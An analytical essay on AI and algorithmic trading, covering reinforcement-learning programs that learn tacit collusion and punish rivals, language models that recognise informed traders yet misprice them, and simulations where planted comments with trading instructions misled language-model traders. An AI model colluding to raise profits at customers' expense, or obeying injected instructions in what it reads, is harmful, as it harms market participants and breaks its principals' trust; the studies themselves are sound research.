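Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, model market makers as learning programs. Each client asks all the market makers for quotes at once. The asset's market price moves at random, and each market maker decides how far above it to sell and how far below it to buy. A narrower quote raises its chance of winning the trade, but the client may still trade with a rival or not trade at all. Holding inventory costs money, and a market maker that reaches its position limit stops quoting on one side.

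Cont and Xiong compare the programs with two benchmarks. Under competition, each market maker's quotes are its most profitable response to the others' quotes. In a cartel, the market makers tell each other their inventories and choose all the quotes to maximize their joint profit. Each program is a neural network that adjusts its quotes to raise its own profit, and the programs share no information. Their spreads settled above the competitive level.

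This competitive level is above break-even, because a market maker that quotes slightly worse than its rivals still wins some clients. The markup over a break-even quote is therefore larger than the gap Cont and Xiong report. But their evidence for collusion is the width of the spread, and width alone does not show that any market maker would have punished a rival for narrowing its spread.

Han's experiments use a simpler market, which makes it easier to see where the wide spreads come from. In the basic version, two Q-learning market makers quote on one side only, and one customer arrives each period and takes the better quote. If their quotes are equal, the market makers split the order. Each market maker can choose between two quotes, which Han gives as distances from the midpoint. The table shows the profits in two versions of this game.

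| Permitted quotes | Both narrow | One narrow, one wide | Both wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.8 | 0.05 each | 0.1 and 0 | 0.4 each |
| 0.41 or 0.8 | 0.205 each | 0.41 and 0 | 0.4 each |

The first version is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. A market maker that undercuts a rival quoting 0.8 earns 0.1 instead of 0.4, so it has no reason to undercut. Quoting 0.8 is the better choice if the rival quotes it more than one time in seven. Han found that the programs could learn to quote 0.8 without communicating.

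This result depends on the programs being unable to quote prices between 0.1 and 0.8, and it requires no threat. If they could also quote 0.7, a program that undercut would earn 0.7 instead of 0.4. *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* supports this reading. It proves that in symmetric two-player games many learning algorithms settle on outcomes where neither player could do better by changing only its own action, and it reports that a large tick size obstructs competition between market makers.

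In the second version, undercutting is profitable, but only by 0.01. The programs still quoted wide some of the time, partly because they choose at random, favouring the quote with the higher estimated profit. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour it. Under Han's formula for the long-run outcome, each program quotes 0.8 about 47% of the time at a temperature of 1, 15% at 0.1 and practically never at 0.01. Much of the apparent cooperation therefore comes from the randomness in their choices. With more permitted quotes, Han found that the programs often avoided the narrowest one at a moderate temperature but favoured it at a low one.

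Han calls these outcomes cooperation rather than collusion because programs without memory cannot punish. He also tried programs with memory, the variant closest to tacit collusion. Those that gave more weight to future profit chose wide spreads more often, even at a low temperature.

Han proves that even with infinitely many market makers, the programs need not settle on the narrowest quote. However, customers trade at the best quote available, and when many programs choose their quotes partly at random, at least one is likely to offer the narrowest.

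*Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (Han, 2022) tested a possible remedy. Many US exchanges pay market makers a rebate on each share they trade and charge the customer a fee, which regulators cap at 0.3 cents a share. The rebate makes every extra customer more valuable, so it should encourage market makers to undercut each other. In the simulations, the scheme lowered customers' total costs only if they were sensitive to the spread, and raised them if the venue already had enough market makers. Because quotes move in whole ticks, a small rebate might not make a market maker narrow its spread by one tick, and customers then paid the old spread plus the fee. Han therefore suggests a minimum rebate as well as a maximum fee.

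Volatile prices also made wide spreads easier to sustain, but Han's assumptions about customers largely explain this. In his formula, the chance that a customer arrives depends on the width of the quotes divided by volatility, so widening the quotes drives away a smaller share of customers when prices are volatile. Doubling the width from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of an arrival from 37% to 14% at a volatility of 1, but only from 78% to 61% at a volatility of 4.

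All three studies include inventory risk, though Han's two-quote game leaves it out, and in most of these markets customers trade less when spreads are wide. But none of the market makers faces informed clients, because the asset's price moves independently of who buys or sells. The studies therefore show that learning market makers can keep spreads wide when there is no adverse selection, but they don't test whether this also happens when some traders are better informed.

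### Informed traders that punish each other

The strongest evidence that trading programs learn to enforce collusion comes from programs acting as informed traders rather than market makers. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, made two Q-learning programs the informed traders in a modified Kyle market. Each period has a new asset, whose value averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 1. Both programs know the value exactly and choose how much to buy or sell, while noise traders submit a random order.

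Dou and colleagues add a group of investors who ignore news. These investors sell when the price is above 1 and buy when it is below. In the main version, the number of units they trade is 500 times the difference between the price and 1, so each unit the other traders buy raises the price by about 0.002. The market maker is a formula that weighs the cost of inventory against pricing errors, using data from the last 10,000 periods. Replacing the formula with a Q-learning program did not change the main results.

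Informed traders can collude by trading less, as in the original Kyle market. The table applies the study's formulas to an asset worth 1 more than average. The middle row shows the order size inferred from the programs' average profit when there is little noise.

| | Units each trader buys | Share of the mispricing that the price corrects | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 67% | 55.6 |
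| The programs | 146 | 58% | 60.8 |
| Cartel | 125 | 50% | 62.5 |

The programs thus went three quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, and earned about 10% more than competitors would.

The trading programs of Dou and colleagues had far more practice than the market makers of Colliard and colleagues. Each program tried each of its 15 order sizes at random about 1.3 million times, compared with about 90 random trials per price in the earlier study. Each program used the last price, the last value and the current value to choose an order. These made 3,100 different situations, so each order size got an average of about 430 random trials per situation. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and ended each only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

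They then tested for enforcement by forcing one program to trade harder for a single period. That program earned more, and the other earned less. In the next period both programs traded harder than usual and lost profit, then drifted back to smaller orders. Numerical tests suggested that neither program could have gained by slightly changing its strategy.

The programs never see each other's orders. They respond to the price, and when it moves too far towards the asset's value, they treat that as a sign that somebody traded too much. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. To test for it, Dou and colleagues pushed the price with an unexpected noise order, without changing the programs' own orders. A push of 0.25% of a program's usual order brought no response. Pushes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% brought bursts of harder trading that were similar in size, as expected if the programs react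 to a threshold.

The last test removed the previous price from the programs' memory. Without it, they could no longer learn to punish, and their extra profit fell to zero. This is the best evidence that punishment sustained the extra profit.

The programs learned all this without any notion of a rival. Dou and colleagues explain it in steps:

1. While both programs trade mostly at random, large orders earn the most, so their estimates rise.
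2. As the random trials fade, both programs place large orders and compete away each other's profit. The estimates for large orders fall.
3. Eventually small orders look better in periods that follow a moderate price move. Small orders keep the next price move moderate too, so the same situation recurs and their estimates climb.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still look best. The programs return to them for a while, and this works as the punishment.

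A mild punishment is enough to deter deviation, because the most profitable one-period deviation, buying 177 units instead of the programs' usual 146, raises that period's profit by only 3%.

This works only when prices contain very little noise. In the main low-noise experiment, the noise traders' order has a standard deviation of 0.1 units, while the two informed traders together buy almost 300 units when the asset is worth 1 more than average. Price-trigger strategies remained the main route to collusion until the noise reached about 2.7 units, less than 1% of the informed orders. In Kyle's original model with one informed trader, noise orders are typically as large as informed ones. The experiment shows that simple programs can learn to enforce collusion when there is almost no noise trading.

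### Over-pruning

With more noise, the extra profits first shrank and then grew again. When the noise had a standard deviation of 100 units, each program earned about 54 per period on average, the same as in the low-noise market. But when Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the first went back to its usual order. The programs held back because they had wrongly learned that trading more aggressively was a bad idea, not because of any threat of retaliation.

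Dou and colleagues call the error over-pruning. Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program loses money, and its estimate of the profit from large orders drops so far that it stops placing them. The estimate then stays too low because the program gets no new results to correct it. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes an unusually large profit and its estimate rises too high, but it keeps placing large orders and later results correct the estimate.

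Large orders suffer most because the same price surprise costs more when it applies to more units. With noise of 100 units, luck typically changes the profit on an order of 177 units by about 35, while placing that order instead of the usual 146 gains about 2. With noise of 0.1 units, luck changes the profit by only about 0.04.

The two routes respond differently to noise, which weakens punishment but strengthens over-pruning. Making the programs more patient raised profits in the low-noise market, as theory predicts for threats, but made almost no difference in the noisy one. Adding traders lowered profits in both markets, although in the low-noise market the decline began only once there were four traders. In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues also report that profits in noisy markets rose when the programs gave more weight to recent results, because luck then distorted the programs'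 estimates more.

Over-pruning resembles the errors of the learning market makers. In Guarino and colleagues' study, a run of losses made programs permanently abandon narrow spreads, and here it makes them abandon large orders. Both mistakes benefit the programs as a group, because they give up the competitive action.

### Liquidity and price accuracy

Both routes make prices less accurate, because informed traders who hold back reveal less of what they know. In the low-noise market, the price corrects 58% of the mispricing, compared with 67% under competition, so the remaining error is a quarter larger.

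The effect on liquidity depends more on how one measures it. Dou and colleagues count a market as liquid if a noise trader's order hardly changes the market maker's position, and by that measure both routes reduce liquidity. But in their main market, the investors who ignore news take almost every order, whatever the informed traders do. The market maker's inventory stays close to zero and the price still moves by about 0.002 per unit, so the collusion would barely affect someone who wants to trade one more unit.

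For the same reason, this market maker does not lose money to adverse selection. Its pricing formula gives its estimate of the asset's value a weight of less than one in a million. It breaks even in every setting, and the investors who ignore news bear most of the losses. In the low-noise market they lose about 108 per period, the amount the two programs gain. In the noisy market they lose 88 and the noise traders lose 20.

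Dou and colleagues also tried a market with only a hundredth of this outside demand, and found no punishment at either level of noise. They attribute this to the market maker putting more weight on accurate prices, which forces informed traders to be cautious and makes prices harder to read. Their own formula, though, still gives the estimate of the asset's value a weight of only 0.4%. Noise may be a simpler explanation, because informed orders are about a hundred times smaller in this market. Even the lower level of noise is about 3% of their size, above the level at which the punishment route worked before.

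Kyle's original model is a better guide to how collusion among informed traders would affect a market maker that does price information. Suppose the noise order and the asset's value both have a standard deviation of 1. With two competing informed traders, the break-even lambda, the price change per unit of order flow, is 0.47. If the two form a cartel and the market maker adjusts to it, lambda rises to 0.50, because a given order now implies a larger mispricing. The market maker still breaks even, noise traders pay 6% more, and the informed traders' combined profit rises by 6%, compared with 12.5% if the market maker did not adjust. A market maker could therefore charge more per unit because its customers were colluding, even if it was not colluding itself.

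### Does this count as collusion?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the study's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, so that traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could gain in the short run by trading more aggressively, at the others' expense.

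This definition answers Brown's objection, but a more serious one remains. The definition does not require enforcement, so it also covers programs that hold back by mistake. Dou and colleagues concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion by the stricter standard of Calvano and colleagues. They reply that over-pruning is just as robust as punishment and has largely the same effects on profits, liquidity and the accuracy of prices, so anyone concerned with market quality has to understand both.

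The reply is reasonable about the harm, but the cause still matters because it determines how long high profits are likely to last. A trader who faces a threat of retaliation gains nothing by deviating, even if it understands the market perfectly. A trader surrounded by over-pruned programs could profit by trading more aggressively, and the programs would not respond, at least until they had learned from their losses. In their March draft, Dou and colleagues argue that nobody would exploit this opportunity, because rivals would upgrade their programs too and everyone's profits would shrink. That argument requires each firm to pass up an immediate gain for fear of how the others will respond, so it again relies on enforcement, this time among the programs' owners.

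Some researchers doubt even the evidence of punishment. Lillo and Macrì (2026), in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, review work in which high prices and apparent punishment both arose because the programs experimented at the same time and changed their estimates slowly. Neither caused the other. The memory test answers this objection well in the low-noise Kyle market, because the profits disappeared when the programs lost the ability to punish. The market-making studies by Cont and Xiong and by Han contain no comparable evidence.

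Lillo and Macrì's own experiment shows how hard it is to tell from outcomes alone whether algorithms are colluding. Two programs each have to sell a large holding of the same asset within a fixed time, and every sale pushes the price down. If they competed, each would rush to sell before the other, while sellers maximizing their joint proceeds would spread their sales evenly. The programs ended up close to this joint optimum, even when price volatility differed from that in training. Lillo and Macrì say only that this might be compatible with tacit collusion.

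A regulator would also need to know which mechanism is at work. Limiting what programs can remember would prevent them from punishing each other, but Dou and colleagues warn that such limits could make over-pruning worse.

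## The case that language models recognise informed trading but respond poorly

Q-learning market makers cover the cost of informed trading without any representation of what an informed trader is. Language models, by contrast, can explain adverse selection before they make a single trade, but they may not reliably act on that explanation when they set prices. A market maker that responds too weakly to informed traders quotes too narrow a spread and loses money, so on this view we should expect spreads that are too narrow as well as spreads that are too wide.

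### Trading with informed counterparties anyway

The most direct evidence comes from the market-making firm Optiver. Its article *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes how Quintin Brown, a trader at the firm, gave language models the same tests as its interns and junior traders. The article is undated but was online by 29 May 2026. Its text does not name the models, and *AI Traders*, from the trader's newsletter Moontower, describes them only as "several leading" ones.

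The models first took Optiver's exam for interns. The median intern scored 61%, and the models did about as well as interns in many areas. Most of their errors came in harder cases, such as quoting prices around an election or a data release. They then played the market-making games that interns use for practice. They could calculate an asset's fair value, point out when they might face adverse selection, and describe a market maker's job as earning the spread while managing risk. The last test was a simulation designed for traders after six months on the job. Newer models did better than older ones on both the exam and the simulation, but they still did worse than Optiver's traders in the simulation.

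The models recognised the danger of dealing with informed traders and could describe how prices should change in response. But even after correctly identifying a counterparty as informed, they sometimes traded with it at prices that would lose money on average.

A market maker can recognise informed trading and still widen its quotes too little. In the Glosten-Milgrom example, where the asset is worth 0 or 100, suppose the market maker thinks a particular counterparty is informed with probability 0.8. The break-even half-spread is then 50 × 0.8 = 40, so it should bid 10 and ask 90. Moving its quotes from 40 and 60 to 30 and 70 follows the textbook advice to widen the spread, but it still loses an average of 20 whenever this counterparty trades.

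Optiver also repeatedly saw a model adjust its price correctly to new information, trade on it, and then fail to adjust when more information arrived. In the same example, with 20% of traders informed, the correct bid and ask are 50 and 69.2 after one purchase, and 60 and 77.1 after two. Suppose one market maker adjusts only after the first purchase, while a rival adjusts after both. Customers then sell to the rival, which pays 60 instead of 50, and buy from the first market maker at its outdated ask of 69.2. The first market maker loses an average of about 7.9 on each of these sales.

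At other times the models were too cautious. They could explain that a trade is worth making when its expected value (the average profit, weighted by probability) is positive, but they often traded less than they should have or put reducing risk ahead of a profitable trade. Optiver counts this among the models' weakest areas.

Quoting every counterparty the same spread could lead a market maker both to accept bad trades and to miss good ones. Suppose one counterparty is informed with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.1, and the break-even half-spreads are 40 and 5. A market maker that quotes a half-spread of 20 to both will lose heavily on trades with the first, and any rival with a better price will take the second's business. Optiver does not report whether its models quoted this way.

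Optiver also does not publish a full protocol, its prompts or how often each mistake occurred, so a reader cannot tell whether the models knowingly traded at a loss in one game out of fifty or in half of them. The firm recruits and trains human traders, so it has some reason to stress what humans do better. Still, no other published test comes as close to testing whether language models can price informed trading as market makers.

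### The gap between knowing and doing

Researchers outside finance call this pattern the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured it in Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model that had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The model first wrote out a standard method for such problems, which scores each option by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for having had few tries. Its calculations pointed to the right option in 89% of cases, but it often did not choose it. One typical error was to pick the best of the options it had already tried. A market maker with this habit would rarely test a narrower spread, so it could get stuck at a high price, much as a Q-learning program does when it stops exploring.

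An agent can also lose money because it lacks information, rather than because it fails to act on what it knows. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) separates these causes by comparing an agent with a benchmark that uses only the information available to the agent. The Glosten-Milgrom ask is one such benchmark, and a market maker that quotes it has made no mistake even when it sells to an informed trader at a loss. Optiver judged its models by expected value, which is also the right standard because it does not penalise them for bad luck.

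Newer models still show a gap between what they recognise and what they do. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied models that moved through simple grid worlds described in text. The models' reports or internal states often contained information about the situation and the value of each action, but their behaviour reflected it less reliably. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it.

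In the cancer study, the most cautious models had the largest gaps because they tended to ask for more information instead of committing to a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, mainly because it committed more readily, often to the wrong treatment. If trading works the same way, a bolder model would miss fewer good trades but might not quote better prices.

Auctions offer a closer parallel to market making. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The highest bidder is usually one who overestimated it, so winning is bad news about the item's value, just as a sale is bad news for a market maker. Bidders who ignore this lose money, which is known as the "winner's curse". In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the winning language models lost money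 on average in every version of a sealed-bid auction in which the winner paid its own bid. Human bidders make the same mistake in laboratory experiments. The language model experiment measured losses from adverse selection, which Optiver does not report. But the models were bidders, not market makers, and their losses do not show whether they could have explained the curse beforehand.

Models in the role of informed trader also seem better at deciding whether to buy or sell than how much to trade. In a game run by the investment firm Elm Wealth, players see the next day's headlines and have $1 million to trade in stocks and bonds. According to Moontower, Claude beat human players 65% of the time, ChatGPT 50%, Grok 43% and Gemini 40%. According to press reports, the models read the news very well but struggled to decide how much to bet.

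### When the instructions set the spread

A market maker can also quote bad prices because its instructions tell it to. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o plays all the main kinds of trader, including the market makers. A standard session has eight agents and lasts 15 to 20 rounds. All the agents use the same model, and only their instructions make one a market maker and another a speculator.

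The market maker's instructions leave it little to decide. They prescribe buy orders 1% to 3% below the current price and sell orders 1% to 3% above it, for a spread "typically 2-6% of price". The sell price must never be more than 10% above the buy price. The instructions also say that the agent should widen its spread when prices are volatile and buy less when its inventory grows too large.

A spread in the prescribed range shows only that the model followed its instructions, not that it priced adverse selection. The instructions never mention informed traders and prescribe the same range regardless of how many there are. The rule about volatility is not enough to account for adverse selection, because the break-even spread depends on the share of informed traders as well as on how much the asset's value can vary.

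The 10% limit could rule out the correct quotes. In the Glosten-Milgrom example with 20% of traders informed, the correct bid is 40 and the correct ask is 60, which is 50% higher. The widest quotes around 50 that the limit allows are about 47.6 and 52.4, and a market maker using them would lose an average of 7.6 per trader.

Lopez-Lira's market also contains little informed trading in the strict sense. A share is worth 28, the expected dividend of 1.40 divided by the interest rate of 5%, and any agent that sees both figures can work this out. Some agents are optimists, instructed to believe that the chance of a high dividend is much higher than the stated 50%, so they are in effect noise traders.

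The greater danger for the market maker is that its instructions tie its quotes to the current price rather than the share's value. In one scenario the price starts at 56, so a market maker that follows its instructions bids about 55 for a share worth 28, and any shareholder who does the division to find that value can profit by selling to it. The market maker's accounts might not show the mistake, because the price stayed far above 28 for all 15 rounds and Lopez-Lira values each agent's final holdings in this scenario at the last market price. When the price started at 14 instead, it rose towards 28.

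Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents follow their instructions even when this loses money, and wrote more bluntly in slides from November 2025 that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so". The paper gives no table of profits to support the claim, and the slides list measures of liquidity and trading costs as still to be determined. But if the claim is correct, it suggests another explanation for Optiver's results. A model told to act as a market maker might trade with an informed counterparty because it treats providing liquidity as its job. Better instructions could then fix the problem without a better model.

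Instructions can also make a model trade too little. *Shifting Power* (Vidler and Walsh, 2025) simulated the Australian government bond market, where clients trade directly with market makers. In the simulation, TRIBE, the language model GPT-4o-mini acted only for the clients, while the market makers were conventional programs. At each step, the model received a client's holdings and decided whether the client wanted to trade now. If so, the direction of the trade, buy or sell, was chosen at random.

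| How clients decided | Share of client assets traded | Average agent lifespan (maximum 1,500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without a language model | 90% | 1,136 steps |
| Language model, prompt about timeliness | 7% | 365 steps |
| Language model, prompt with wording about aversion to trading | 0% | 27 steps |

Vidler and Walsh describe the aversion as slight, yet it stopped trading completely. This was probably partly because a client could answer only yes or no, whereas a reluctant market maker can also widen its spread. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a language model would set quotes, but it shows how much a few words in a prompt can matter. A market maker warned about informed traders in its prompt might also avoid the noise traders it depends on.

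With the prompt about timeliness, far less trading took place than in the version without a language model, even though clients were willing to trade slightly more often on average (22.8% of the time, compared with 20%). Vidler and Walsh attribute the drop to clusters of refusals, because the share of yes answers in any ten decisions ranged from 0% to 100%. That range is weak evidence of clustering. The model said yes 57% of the time, so even independent answers would produce ten refusals in a row about once in every 4,600 sets of ten, and Vidler and Walsh ran each experiment 200 times. The drop in trading is stronger evidence, because average willingness cannot explain it.

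### Would current models do better?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had a language model quote prices against a controlled share of informed traders. The closest is *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), which varies how well informed the market is, but its market makers are reinforcement-learning algorithms. Informed orders hurt these market makers most when the market was poorly informed. When the market was sufficiently informed, the benefit of more accurate prices outweighed the losses from adverse selection.

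In other recent studies, something other than a language model sets the quotes. The market makers in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) are trained learners that don't use a language model, and in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) language models trade against a market maker that always quotes a spread of 0.5%. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model for its agents' trading intentions but a formula for their order prices, because language models are known to be weak with numbers.

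That weakness may no longer matter much. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Optiver tested its models in May 2026 at the latest, before the strongest current ones appeared. Newer models did better than older ones in Optiver's tests, which suggests that current models would do better still, especially at calculating and updating prices. Lopez-Lira's result may well still hold, however, because a more capable model would probably keep to a prescribed spread of 2% to 6% at least as closely as GPT-4o did.

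A language model also does not have to choose every quote itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can get around the knowing-doing gap by writing an algorithm and having a separate program run it. A few lines of code can compute the Glosten-Milgrom quotes and update them after every trade. The code would still need an estimate of the share of informed traders, which in a real market the model would have to infer from order flow.

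## The case that AI traders make liquidity fragile

A market is liquid when people can trade immediately without moving the price much, which is possible only while market makers keep quoting. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system. The Bank lists a speech he gave at a quantitative finance workshop on 11 November 2026, "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported the next day that Hall had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity.

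Hall's (2024) speech *Monsters in the deep?* discussed two ways in which firms that use AI models might endanger financial stability. A Global Trading article of the same title describes his concern about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous programs that human traders may not fully understand. The journalist Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though he named herding as a possible one. In the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*, the committee as a whole similarly warned that firms with more advanced AI strategies could take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks.

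Collusion aside, these warnings treat three different harms as one. Traders can push the price away from the asset's value. They can send orders that are nearly all on one side, so that market makers accumulate inventory. And market makers can withdraw their quotes, or widen them so far that nobody trades. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, the price can be badly wrong while the spread stays at a cent, and market makers can withdraw their quotes even when the last price was exactly right. But one-sided orders can also lead to missing quotes, because a market maker whose inventory reaches its limit has to stop buying or stop selling.

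### How much AI agents trade now

High-frequency programs already do most market making, but AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with some independence, still do very little trading. The main evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

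| What firms let AI agents do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

About 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2% is about two firms, and the figures cover every use of agents, not just trading. Fewer than one firm in ten expects its agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a *Financial Times* report. The article also names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades. Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

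Too few AI agents are trading for market data to confirm or refute Hall's warning yet. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that spreads on UK government bonds stayed within historical norms even as yields rose. That is reassuring about the bond market, but it is almost no evidence about AI agents. The evidence for the warning therefore comes from simulations.

### Wrong prices

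Traders' independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If one trader buys too much and another sells too much, the price barely moves. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross, Eric So and colleagues, measures how far language models share mistakes, which then do not cancel. The models in this study are informed traders, because each sees a noisy estimate of the asset's value.

Ross and colleagues divide each model's order into two parts. One part is proportional to the gap between the asset's value and its price, and pushes the price in the right direction. The other part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. Let σ² be the variance of this remainder for a single model, and let ρ be the average correlation between the remainders of two models. The average remainder of N models then has a variance of

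(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks towards zero as more models trade, but the second does not depend on N, so adding traders cannot bring the total below it.

To estimate the floor, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between value and price, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario from each model and removed the part that the gap explained. For a single model the remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives these variances for larger groups:

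| Number of models | Variance if they were independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 7 | 0.0030 | 0.0116 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

More capable models were more alike. Across the 21 pairs, two factors together explained 58% of the variation in correlation: the pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether the same company made both models. Having the same maker had no significant effect of its own. A firm therefore cannot assume that its trading will differ from a competitor's just because they buy their models from different companies.

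The statistical evidence for this finding is weaker than it looks, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs and the pairs are therefore not independent. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' opinions, so two models that both read an analyst's opinion correctly count as correlated. Weaker models probably also give less consistent answers, which lowers their measured correlation. Most importantly, Ross and colleagues show that correlation rises with capability, but not that the floor does. The floor depends on σ² as well as ρ, so if ρ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while σ² halved, the floor would stay the same.

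Language models then traded a single asset alongside noise traders for 100 rounds. The asset's value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market used only one of three language models. The price moved in proportion to the difference between buy and sell orders. As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the value more closely. The table shows the results when no noise traders were left.

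| Model | Units ordered per unit of mispricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three, left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Optiver saw a similar reluctance to trade in its tests. The general improvement is to be expected, since the experiment replaces traders who know nothing about the value with traders who receive an estimate of it. But the result shows that correlated trading can be harmless, because the models' agreement corrects the price faster when their shared information is right.

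The result reversed when the shared information was wrong. In every round, every model read eight comments, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When the estimate was 120, a model that accepted this would value the asset at 92 to 96 and sell at 100 when it should have bought. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the comments were a mix of ordinary market news, the figure was 100% for all three.

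This is a severe test. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the models may partly have been obeying them, as Lopez-Lira's agents obeyed instructions when doing so lost them money. The asset made no payments during the session that could have exposed the comments as false. The noise traders did better only because they could not read the comments. The experiment shows that false information can lead a whole population of language models to trade against the correct price, but with no human traders for comparison, it does not show that people would have resisted it better.

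Volatility also rose as language models replaced noise traders, even when the comments were harmless. Some of that increase is desirable, because a price has to move to follow a jump from 100 to 120.

These results measure how accurate prices are. They don't test whether liquidity would survive, because the simulated market maker must always quote a spread of 0.5% around the current price. At a price of 100, it bids 99.75 and asks 100.25. Just after the value jumps to 120, it loses 19.75 on every unit it sells to an informed trader, and it would need 79 trades with noise traders, at 0.25 each, to recover the loss on one unit. A market maker with a choice would widen its spread or stop quoting.

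### One-sided orders

Correlated orders can strain a market maker even when the price is right. Suppose a market maker can hold at most 500 shares, long or short, and 20 traders each send an order that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 50 shares. If the orders are independent, their total has a standard deviation of about 224 shares and exceeds the limit about 2.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.48, the level that Ross and colleagues found between models' remainders, the standard deviation is about 710 shares and the total exceeds the limit almost half the time. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee also thinks liquidity could come under pressure even if every AI system worked as intended.

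Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, studied what makes language models trade on the same side. Each market had 15 traders, five run by each of three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The agents were ordinary traders, like the customers a market maker would face, and could buy, sell or do nothing. Li and Bandyopadhyay changed only the wording of a company announcement and counted the orders that followed.

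When Mistral agents read a factual text announcing layoffs, they traded at 14% of their opportunities. When they read a longer text that explained and interpreted the news, they traded at 75% and only bought. Across 30 markets, sell orders in the announcement round outnumbered buy orders by 54 with the factual text, while buy orders outnumbered sell orders by 55 with the longer one. A market maker that updated its estimate from order flow would have lowered its quotes in the first case and raised them in the second, although the layoffs were the same.

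A similar change of wording in an announcement about new shares barely changed the total excess of sells over buys, which went from 26 to 29. The Qwen agents sold much more, but the Llama agents sold less and the Mistral agents bought more. Different models can therefore offset each other, but whether they do depends on the news. When one model ran all the traders, nothing offset its reaction. In the rounds around the share announcement, every order was a buy in the all-Mistral markets and a sell in the all-Qwen markets, while only four of the 30 mixed markets were completely one-sided.

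These orders were too small to threaten liquidity. The swing of 109 orders after the layoff news comes to fewer than four orders per market, each for at most five shares. Li and Bandyopadhyay had placed standing orders for 300 shares on each side, at 99.5 and 100. In the runs they checked, the agents' orders never totaled more than 94 shares on either side, so the price stayed between those two levels. The experiment shows how a piece of text can make order flow one-sided, but not how a market maker with limited inventory would respond.

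One-sided orders from similar models could also mislead a market maker. In the Glosten-Milgrom example with 20% of traders informed, three buys in a row raise the market maker's estimate of the asset's value from 50 to 77.1. That is correct if the three buyers decided independently. If they were copies of one model reading the same news, their three orders contain only as much information as one, and the estimate should be 60. The market maker has made money on these buyers, since it sold them three units, each worth 60, at prices of 60, 69.2 and 77.1. But it now bids 69.2, so anyone who realises that the buyers were copies can profit by selling to it.

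The main contrary evidence comes from Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve, who had language models repeat a classic experiment on herding, the tendency to copy earlier traders instead of using one's own information. According to Li and Bandyopadhyay's summary, the models relied more on their private information and herded less than the human professionals in the original experiment.

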